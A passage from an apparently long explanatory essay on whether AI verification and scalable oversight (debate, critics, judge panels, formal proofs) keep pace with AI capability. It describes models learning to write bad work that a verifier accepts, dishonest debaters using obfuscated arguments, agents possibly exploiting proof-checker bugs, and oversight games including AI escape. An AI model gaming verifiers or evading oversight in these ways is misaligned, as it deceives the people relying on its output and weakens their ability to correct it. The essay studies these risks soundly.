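If B's errors are random, training with B still improves the model. Once 95% of the memos are good, only about 3% of those that B approves are bad, because there are far fewer bad memos, not because B has become better at spotting them. Random errors therefore delay both training and oversight, and longer training helps with both. This is probably the best case for the symmetry claim. But B contributes little by this stage, since only 5% of the memos would be bad without any check, and about four out of five that B rejects are good.

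In the last row, the model has learned to write the kind of bad memo that B always accepts, and half its memos are still bad. Because B also rejects a tenth of the good memos, 53% of the approved memos are bad, compared with 50% if no one checked. Training has stalled and oversight has failed, but oversight has lost more. The model writes as many good memos as it did at the start, while B's approval has gone from weak evidence that a memo is good to very slight evidence that it is bad.

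The approval rate is also highest in this case, at 95%. B originally accepted 90% of good memos and 50% of bad ones, so it couldn't have approved 95% of any mixture at those rates. Someone who had measured them would notice that something was wrong, but anyone else would probably take the 95% as good news.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot

A verifier can also get worse without any model learning to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17%. The figure comes from an experiment in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models each solved problems and judged the others' solutions. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and all had known answers. The judging model saw the problem and a proposed solution, but not the known answer.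 It reasoned about the solution before marking it correct or incorrect.

That verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, was checking mathematics solutions. It caught most of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but missed most of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The same trend appeared in all three subjects and with nearly every verifier.

Zhou and colleagues compared rejection rates only on problems that every model got wrong at least once, because strong models might fail on harder problems, where anyone would struggle to judge the answer. They also found that difficulty had no consistent effect on how often verifiers caught wrong answers, but it did affect how often they recognized right ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, verifiers in this experiment rejected 49.0% of the correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. Verifiers tended to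 solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on a hard problem they often rejected a right answer because their own was wrong.

Errors by strong models are easier to miss. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, but a strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so that the solution reads well but reaches the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer in those written by more capable models.

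Part of the fall from 68% to 17% may instead be due to shared blind spots, since the strong model and the verifier both belonged to the Qwen family. Zhou and colleagues mention concurrent work which found that models from different families check each other particularly well. Shared blind spots can't explain the whole trend, though, because it also appeared with verifiers from other families.

Better verifiers helped little with hard problems and with solutions from strong models, where help was most needed. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65% even for the most capable verifiers, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. When strong models wrote the solutions, filtering with GPT-4o raised the share of correct ones by at most about ten percentage points, and a 7-billion-parameter verifier did nearly as well.

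Approved answers don't necessarily get worse as models get stronger, because stronger models make fewer mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers from both models. If half of the weak model's answers are right, about 26% of its approved answers are wrong. The strong model has to get about 72% of its answers right for its approved answers to be equally reliable. The improvement from 50% to 72% therefore only makes up for the verifier's weaker performance on the strong model's answers. Any improvement beyond that makes the approved answers more reliable.

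Checking adds less when the model is stronger. In one comparison on fairly easy problems, Gemma2-27B began 10.3 points ahead of the smaller Gemma2-9B, and filtering both models' solutions with GPT-4o cut the lead to 2.5 points. With a strong model, people depend more on the model usually being right. They can measure how often it is right on mathematics problems with an answer key, but not on three-year research strategies.

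This finding favours the rival view only if the strong model got its skill from a source that the person judging its open-ended work can't use, such as answer keys or practice on checkable tasks. Otherwise, poor verification would hold back training too, because a verifier that accepted 83% of wrong answers would provide a very poor reward. The verifiers in the experiment were language models, and people may notice different things, but a coherent argument with one early mistake is a familiar way to mislead human readers too.

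### How much checking people can do

Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake has limited time. If a system writes 500 memos a week and the director can read five carefully, the other 495 go unread.

Sampling helps somewhat with this. Suppose the director reads 60 memos chosen at random and finds nothing wrong. If more than 5% of all the memos were bad, a random sample of 60 would contain no bad ones less than one time in twenty. The director can then reasonably decide to use the system, relying on an average much as training does. But the director still doesn't know which of the unread memos are bad, so sampling helps little where a single bad memo could do great harm. It also works only if the director can recognise a bad memo.

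Catalini and colleagues build their economic model around this shortage of human time. They line up all tasks in order of how hard they are to automate, from i = 0 to i = 1, and give each task two costs. In the simplest version of the model, the cost to automate a task is

c_A(i) = i / K

where K stands for computing power together with the knowledge that systems can reuse. The cost to verify the result is

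c_H(i) = w · t(i) / S

where w is the wage, t(i) is the time until the outcome of the task becomes known, and S is the reviewer's stock of experience. The waiting time counts as a cost even if reading the work takes an hour, because the reviewer stays responsible for a mistake until it comes to light. That is why the research memo is so expensive to verify in this model. Experience makes verification cheaper because an expert can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it. In the fuller version, experts' wages rise with their experience, possibly faster than their speed, so hiring better reviewers may not save any money.

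A firm automates a task when c_A is below the wage and verifies the result when c_H is below its verification budget. The share of tasks that pass the first test is m_A, and the share that pass the second is m_H. Their difference, m_A − m_H, is what Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap. (It compares shares of tasks across a whole economy, so it is not the same thing as a verification gap.)

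In the simple version, the share of tasks worth automating, m_A, equals w times computing power, K, until it reaches 1. Doubling K therefore doubles m_A, up to that limit. More computing power does not change m_H, because K does not appear in the cost to verify.

It may even reduce m_H indirectly. Reviewers gain experience through routine work or simulated practice, and lose a fixed fraction d of it each year, so S settles at

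S = (routine work + simulated practice) / d

If automation takes away half of the routine work and nothing replaces it, reviewers eventually have half as much experience and every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop, because the juniors who would have become the next reviewers lose the practice. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports that research cited in the paper found a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. The model predicts this kind of change, but the figure doesn't show that anybody has become worse at checking.

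### Whether the gap counts the right tasks

In this model, the danger comes from the Runaway Risk Zone, which consists of tasks that firms automate even though nobody can afford to check them. The measurability gap is the difference between two totals, so it can differ from the number of tasks in that zone. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks.

| Tasks worth automating | Tasks people can afford to check | m_A − m_H | Automated but uncheckable |
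|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 6 | 5 to 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The gap is zero in the first two rows. In the first, people can check everything that AI does. In the second, four of the six automated tasks go unchecked, but the total doesn't show this because it also counts tasks 7 to 10, which people can check but AI doesn't do. Between the second row and the third, the gap grows from 0 to 0.4 although the number of uncheckable tasks stays the same, because people can check all the newly automated tasks.

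Writing s for the share of tasks that are both worth automating and affordable to check, the quantity that matters is m_A − s, and

m_A − s = (m_A − m_H) + (m_H − s)

The last bracket is the share of tasks that people can check but that are not yet worth automating. This share is never negative, so the measurability gap may understate the share of automated tasks that nobody can afford to check, but never overstates it.

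Catalini and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the gap is a net figure which can be negative, and that m_A − s is what drives the risk. They defend the gap as a rough gauge because the two quantities become equal once every task is worth automating, as in the third row, and because they expect automation to grow faster than affordable checking. However, they go on using the gap in their equation for alignment, by which they mean how far AI systems stick to what people intended. In that equation, oversight raises alignment τ towards 1 and a positive gap lowers it, so that it settles at

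τ = T / (T + η · gap)

where T is the time people spend on oversight and η is how sensitive alignment is to the gap. With T = 0.1 and η = 1, alignment in the third row settles at 0.2. In the second row, where the gap is zero, it settles at 1, which is perfect alignment, even though just as many tasks go unchecked. The model's measure of harmful unverified work is then zero as well, since it multiplies the unverified share by 1 − τ.

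On one reading, the symmetry claim implies that the Runaway Risk Zone is empty, so m_A − s is zero. The measurability gap can't show whether this is true, because the gap can be zero even when there are many automated tasks that nobody can check.

We also can't tell from the model how large either quantity is today, because Catalini and colleagues did not fit it to data. They chose the values behind the curves in their figures for illustration, and nobody has estimated m_A, m_H or s for a real economy.

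### A proof that machines could check in a day

Mathematics in 2026 is a rough test, because AI produced a lot of it very quickly and only some came with formal proofs, which a computer can check.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November was the largest and most famous case. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks on the day of the proof's release. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and an independently written checker then accepted the complete proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped find the proof. This connection matters less than it might seem, because the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run, and dozens of people compiled the proof themselves.

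The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the four things they confirmed before declaring the proof correct:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had gone over it.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with what the code proves.
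- The proof is valid according to several different checkers.

Only the first of these needs much human judgement, and people had already done that work. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement well before anyone had a proof, so the people who wrote the statement couldn't have adjusted it to fit the proof.

Here the work became easier to check as well as to produce. In the terms of Catalini and colleagues' model, the wait for a verdict fell from the months or years that experts might need for a proof of this size to about a day, and computers did most of the checking. So human time doesn't always limit verification while computing power drives automation; that depends on whether people have a program that can take over the checking.

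That program has to be sound. Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, to check each step. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and that people found several in the kernel and in other proof checkers. A bug that let through a false proof could be exploited, and some people worried that an AI agent might look for one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone had told it to.

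The Lean community responded by encouraging more independent checkers, because a false proof would have to pass every checker people use. There are now 36. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Few verifiers in other fields have had this much scrutiny.

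### What the checker leaves to people

As with the Riemann hypothesis, people have to check that a formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, shows how easily it may not. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. One can write this in two lines of Lean that look right and compile, but the resulting statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

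This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. It acts as a false negative. The more dangerous slip makes a statement too easy to prove, for instance by imposing conditions that no object can meet, so that any claim about such objects is trivially true. Lean would correctly accept a proof, but the theorem would be worthless. Both kinds occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were empty in this way and others that were impossible to prove. A computer confirmed 398 of the findings.

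How much a person still has to read depends on how much of the groundwork experts have already checked. A competent Lean user can spot the mistake about zero at a glance. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, uses more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib, because the library doesn't yet define all the concepts in the conjecture.

The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point, because a wrong entry in such an exact list would probably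 make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. However, the proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

In these cases, formal proof lets people check the definitions instead of the argument, which nearly always saves a lot of time. But an expert still has to read thousands of lines of definitions. Until someone has done so, nobody fully understands the statement that was proved, even though the checker has a perfect record of verifying proofs.

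People also have to understand the mathematics to use its ideas elsewhere. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof but did not explain it, and wrote that they looked forward to mathematicians doing so.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of errors. Around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did.

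That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts that only people or other AI models can check. OpenAI estimates that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, and warns that results without formal proofs might contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). If a specialist needed a week for each manuscript, which is very little time for research mathematics, checking all 400 once would take one person about eight working years. Specialists can share the work, but only a few people in the world may be qualified to judge any one manuscript.

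Even the manuscripts with code need some human attention. Xena's post counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary from the same paper instead, which the post calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who hears that 45% of the papers come with checked code could easily assume that it does.

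By mid-November nobody had systematically gone through the four checks for the whole collection. The post's author had no reason to expect failures and pointed out that anyone could do the work. But the work can require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

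The release shows that output can outpace checking, since one company produced in a day more mathematics than people can check in years. It does not prove the rival view, because it is weaker evidence that ability can outpace checking. That would require knowing how many of the 400 unchecked manuscripts are correct, and the three withdrawals set only a minimum for the number of faulty ones. Even if most are correct, the model may well have become so good at informal proofs by practising on formal ones, where it had an exact verifier. OpenAI has not said enough about the training to settle whether it did.

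The backlog may also be temporary. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work for some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system wrote the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The line counts exaggerate the difference because AI-written proofs are much longer than necessary, but formal proofs still take far less time than they did. If this trend continues, most of the 400 manuscripts could have formal proofs before specialists read them.

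Not everyone wants this to happen as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to that goal but warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. One obvious risk is that people or AI systems will build on thousands of definitions that no expert has read.

The research memo can't be checked this way. Someone could define a formal measure of a project's value and have a computer prove that the memo's choice of projects gives the highest total. But the two directors would then argue about the measure, and a proof checker can't help resolve that disagreement.

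## Whether AI assistance lets weaker judges keep up

A director who can't tell whether a research memo is sound could ask a second AI model to look for weak points in it. This is an example of scalable oversight, the use of AI to help a weaker judge assess a stronger system. If such methods work well enough, people's judgement could improve along with the systems they oversee, and there would be few tasks on which AI gets better without anyone being able to tell.

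### Making the question smaller

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue before a judge who knows less than they do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a long change to a program might go.

1. One model writes the code and claims that it works.
2. The other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
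3. The first traces through the function and argues that the value is right.
4. The second picks out one step of the trace, a call to a software library, and claims that the library behaves differently.
5. The first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library.
6. The judge looks up the version and decides who is right.

The judge can do this without understanding the rest of the code. In training, the verdict becomes the reward for both models.

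Consultancy uses only one model, which argues for an answer while the judge asks it questions. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline for debate. The judge has to think of the right question and be able to check the reply, without an opposing model's help. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) cite experiments from 2023 in which the consultant caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

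Decomposition splits a task into parts, has people or models judge each part, and combines the verdicts. In 2020 Saunders and colleagues tried this with judges who each saw a single step of an argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even if judges get each step right 95% of the time, independently, they get every step of a 20-step argument right only 36% of the time.

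All of these methods need someone who can settle the question that remains at the end. A debate about the funding memo might come down to whether the budget counts a salary twice, which the director can check in a minute. It might instead come down to whether demand for a new kind of battery will double within three years. That is a much narrower question than whether the memo is sound, but the director still can't answer it.

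### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge with little computing power can correctly decide very large problems by watching a debate between two much more powerful models. If an answer depends on a calculation with a million steps, the model defending it states the result at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check.

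This requires the honest model to be able to find the mistake in every round. The proof guarantees this by assuming both models have unlimited computing power. Realistic models have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that nobody can find without a lot of work.

The standard example is a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range where the smaller factor would have to be into ten parts, and claims that each part contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to pick one to challenge and will probably pick a true one, and then the dishonest debater wins.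 Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged naturally in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

An earlier response, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debater to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. This removes the problem but saves much less work, because the programmer in the example would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

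Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's task. In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns them probabilities without having to find the flaw. For the ten ranges, the estimator can answer that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, even though the whole claim has no chance of being true. The prover must now choose a subclaim and bet that its probability is too high or too low. If it bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average gain of zero, so a prover who also can't find the flaw can't expect to gain from it.

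The guarantee for false claims is fairly strong. On average, an estimator can withstand any dishonest prover using not much more computing power than the prover. The computing power needed rises steeply with the number of subclaims at each step (the bound contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, about a billion for ten), so the prover must split each claim into only a few parts at a time.

The guarantee for true claims needs two further assumptions. The honest prover must be able to answer every subquestion that its argument raises, and the argument must be stable. If each subclaim turns out wrong with probability at most ε, stability requires that

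(probability that the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

where a smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Serious flaws in a few of them won't change what the majority found, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are. By contrast, a deduction with ten steps that are all necessary has a ρ of 10, the worst possible value for ten subclaims. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for an argument with d levels of splitting. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the deduction.

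If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the prover loses. The method therefore accepts some false negatives to guard against false positives, which suits someone who has to rely on a single verdict. The definition of stability in the paper's first version caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

These proofs have little bearing on tasks where people are systematically wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. Even a perfect debate judged by physicists who believed in the aether would have upheld that belief.

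### A judge who sometimes slips

Zhang and colleagues allow for ordinary human mistakes. In their protocol, a person reviews a model's claim through a series of small checks, rejects it at the first failure and accepts it after enough passes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done properly, and c the lowest chance that the person does the check properly. Then a false claim passes one check with probability at most

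1 − c(1 − q)

and passes n checks with at most the nth power of that, however cleverly the model adapts its answers. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

Their running example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and checks randomly chosen ones against the records. If one of 50 requirements is broken, a single random check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Even an organiser who makes no mistakes would need 149 random checks to bring the risk of accepting the bad schedule below 5%, whereas checking every requirement once would take only 50.

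The method does better when each check is likely to expose a fault. To test whether a model has multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers) correctly, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In a worked example, five such checks keep the risk of accepting a wrong product below 3.3% and accept a right one at least 91% of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort leaves a risk of up to 6.2%, because the longer job is easier to get wrong. But Zhang and colleagues assumed the human error rates behind these figures, and if the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, its risk falls to 3.4%. Their simulations also used language models instead of people. When one model questioned another, the answers it accepted without revision were more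 accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

Using this protocol on the research memo would require knowing q. That means having a set of checks that any bad memo fails with a known probability, and nobody has one.

### When a critic helps the judge

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text they could not see, when the debaters could quote relevant passages from it. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found weaker effects, or none, when judges could see everything. The memo is more like the second case, because the director can read all of it.

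*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this harder case with language models in every role. A strong model proposes an answer, a second copy acts as critic and says whether it agrees, and both argue for their positions. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. The comparison condition, consultancy, has no critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, with hidden tests or solutions to show who was right.

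The judge was scored on macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly even if most answers are right.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
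| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. In the pairings where debate worked, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, and their rate of rejecting right ones stayed about the same. (The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge.)

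Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the lone judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. Neither condition held where debate failed. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time. When it judged correctly with a critic, it had done so only 16% to 31% of the time, and it tended to summarise what the critic had said. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

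Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Letting the two sides answer each other changed few verdicts, so the method needs few resources, but it is also rather unlike the debates in the theory, where the questions get smaller each round.

When debate worked, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The judge's performance therefore largely reflected the critic's ability, and a director in this position would be relying on the critic about as much as on personal judgement. That is fine if the critic is honest and competent. Nobody had trained these critics to win arguments, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a critic has an incentive to mislead the judge.

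### People tend to believe the model

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with human judges who knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They got about 55% right on their own and 71% right after questioning GPT-3.5, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

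Half of the judges first read the model's arguments for both options, a kind of one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no overall benefit. The arguments did help when the model was wrong.

In the second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 such questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. Researching the questions made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

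So people in both studies would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. But their verdicts were still somewhat informative. In the first study the model was wrong 192 times, and people reached the right answer in 72 of those cases. Their overall score of 71% implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones, for a J of about 0.2. This slightly overstates how well they judged, since in 20 of the 72 cases the model had produced arguments for the right answer during the conversation. Answers they accepted were right about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for all answers, and most of the answers they rejected were also right.

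A J of 0.2 is not much help to someone who has to act on one answer. In training, it would be enough to make wrong answers steadily rarer if the judges' mistakes were random, but they probably weren't. People who trust an answer because a capable model gave it will keep making that mistake, and a model in training can learn to sound even more trustworthy.

Results had looked better in 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that people's own knowledge explains part of this advantage. Someone who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest will beat the model without judging its arguments. This strategy works less well as models surpass their users' knowledge.

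Both studies used non-experts, models that are now old, and very simple forms of help. A good critic might have helped these people more, as it helped some of the model judges.

### Stronger systems are harder to oversee

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent, and used the results to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage can expect to score about 91% of the available points.

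| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three games, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. In all four games, success generally fell as the gap widened.

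These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and if each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

Some of the detailed results were more encouraging. Stronger models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because their hidden faults worked more often, not because the faults were harder to spot. Engels and colleagues also extrapolated from trends among early-2025 models that were prompted to play the opponent. The percentages are therefore best read as a rough warning that oversight doesn't automatically keep pace.

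### What an answer key hides

Nearly all of these experiments used tasks with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the judges. The programs had hidden tests, the puzzles had hidden solutions, and experts had checked the law and surgery questions. (Wargames was an exception, since another language model decided whether the AI had escaped.)

This probably makes assistance look more useful than it would be for the research memo. A model that is good at criticising programs may owe much of that skill to training on programs that a computer could check. No such training exists for three-year research strategies, so the critic may be no better than the director at judging them. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate, but that test can't be run here because it needs an answer key.

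They hope that debate will help with open-ended work by turning a vague judgement into specific objections, such as that a scientific proposal contains a hidden causal assumption, but they say they haven't tested this. Debate seems likely to help with faults that are easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out, such as a contradiction on page 30 of the memo that the director might have missed. But a critic's claim that the memo overrates battery research is only a second opinion.

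### Nine judges, two votes

If one AI judge or critic might be wrong, the obvious remedy is to ask several. The finding that nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine models came from seven families, and their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority answer of 100 people counted as the truth. Kohli then calculated

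effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an r of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

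Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on these tasks, so people share errors too, but less than AI models do. The comparison favours people because the majority's answer was treated as correct, so a mistake that most people make, like believing in the aether, would have counted as the right answer.

Using more accurate judges doesn't stop them from making the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on 400 pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each model chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The paper also tested a panel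 of ten judges, made by giving five smaller open models two different prompts each. These judges were much less accurate, but their ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

A panel can be more independent without being more accurate. One that mixed leading and smaller models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes but did slightly worse than the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%). Shared errors are still a particular worry for oversight, because a model that has learned to satisfy one of these judges with bad answers will probably satisfy the others with the same answers. Using one company's model to score rubric rewards and another's to evaluate the result may therefore provide less protection than it seems.

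### A better judge is also a better reward

Scalable oversight, usually thought of as safety research, can also improve training, because better verdicts make better rewards. Elasky and colleagues present debate as a way to label answers for training, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues want it to provide a training signal on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

Suppose verifier B accepts 90% of good memos and 50% of bad ones, and a critic helps it cut the second figure to 40%. Elasky and colleagues found improvements of about this size in their best cases. J rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so if the errors are random, a model late in training needs a fifth fewer steps to reach the same quality. The critic also helps the director. If half of all memos are good, the share of bad memos among the approved ones falls from 36% to 31%.

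The effect on training could be much larger if the critic exposes a fault that the judge always missed, such as the false assumptions the memo reviewer never noticed. The reviewer can then tell good memos from bad, so training can reward the model for writing sound ones. This supports the symmetry claim, because supplying the missing judgement helps both the model and its overseer.

It also means that progress in oversight doesn't necessarily widen the margin of safety. The improved model will make subtler mistakes, and the reviewer will need a better critic to find them. Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics, so it isn't obvious whether mistakes become easier or harder to catch overall. A developer could use a judging method only to audit finished models, not to train them, which would also keep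 the models from learning its weak points. But a reliable judge of open-ended work would be a very valuable source of training rewards, which the developer would be giving up.

To learn which effect is larger, researchers would have to measure both at once. Elasky and colleagues measured only the verdicts, and warn that better labels don't guarantee better models. Recchia and colleagues went slightly further and had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning it on 72 new questions. GPT-3.5 normally got 75% of these right, and the best participant's method raised its score to 84.9%. So a good overseer's questions can make the model more accurate, although here they changed only its prompt, not its training.

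In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write solutions that a small verifier could check. Zhang and colleagues report that people with limited time then found the solutions easier to check as well. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, despite its faults, comes closer to measuring both effects. Rewarding real correctness made the models better at the tasks and made their wrong answers less misleading. But that reward came from an answer key. To test a better judge instead, researchers could train one copy of a model on the verdicts of people working alone and another on the verdicts of people with a critic. They could then compare how often each copy is right and how well new reviewers, with and without the critic, can tell when it is wrong.

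## AI research as the test case: making systems capable and making them safe

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research. This includes both research that makes systems more capable and alignment research, which tries to make systems do what people intend. Both kinds involve judgements that no program can check, such as which experiment is worth running or what a surprising result means. If the lack of reliable verification slows both kinds equally, alignment research has a fair chance of keeping up as AI takes over more of the work. If it slows alignment research more, companies could learn to build powerful systems well before anyone can tell whether they are safe.

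### The argument for asymmetry

The argument that alignment research suffers more has four premises.

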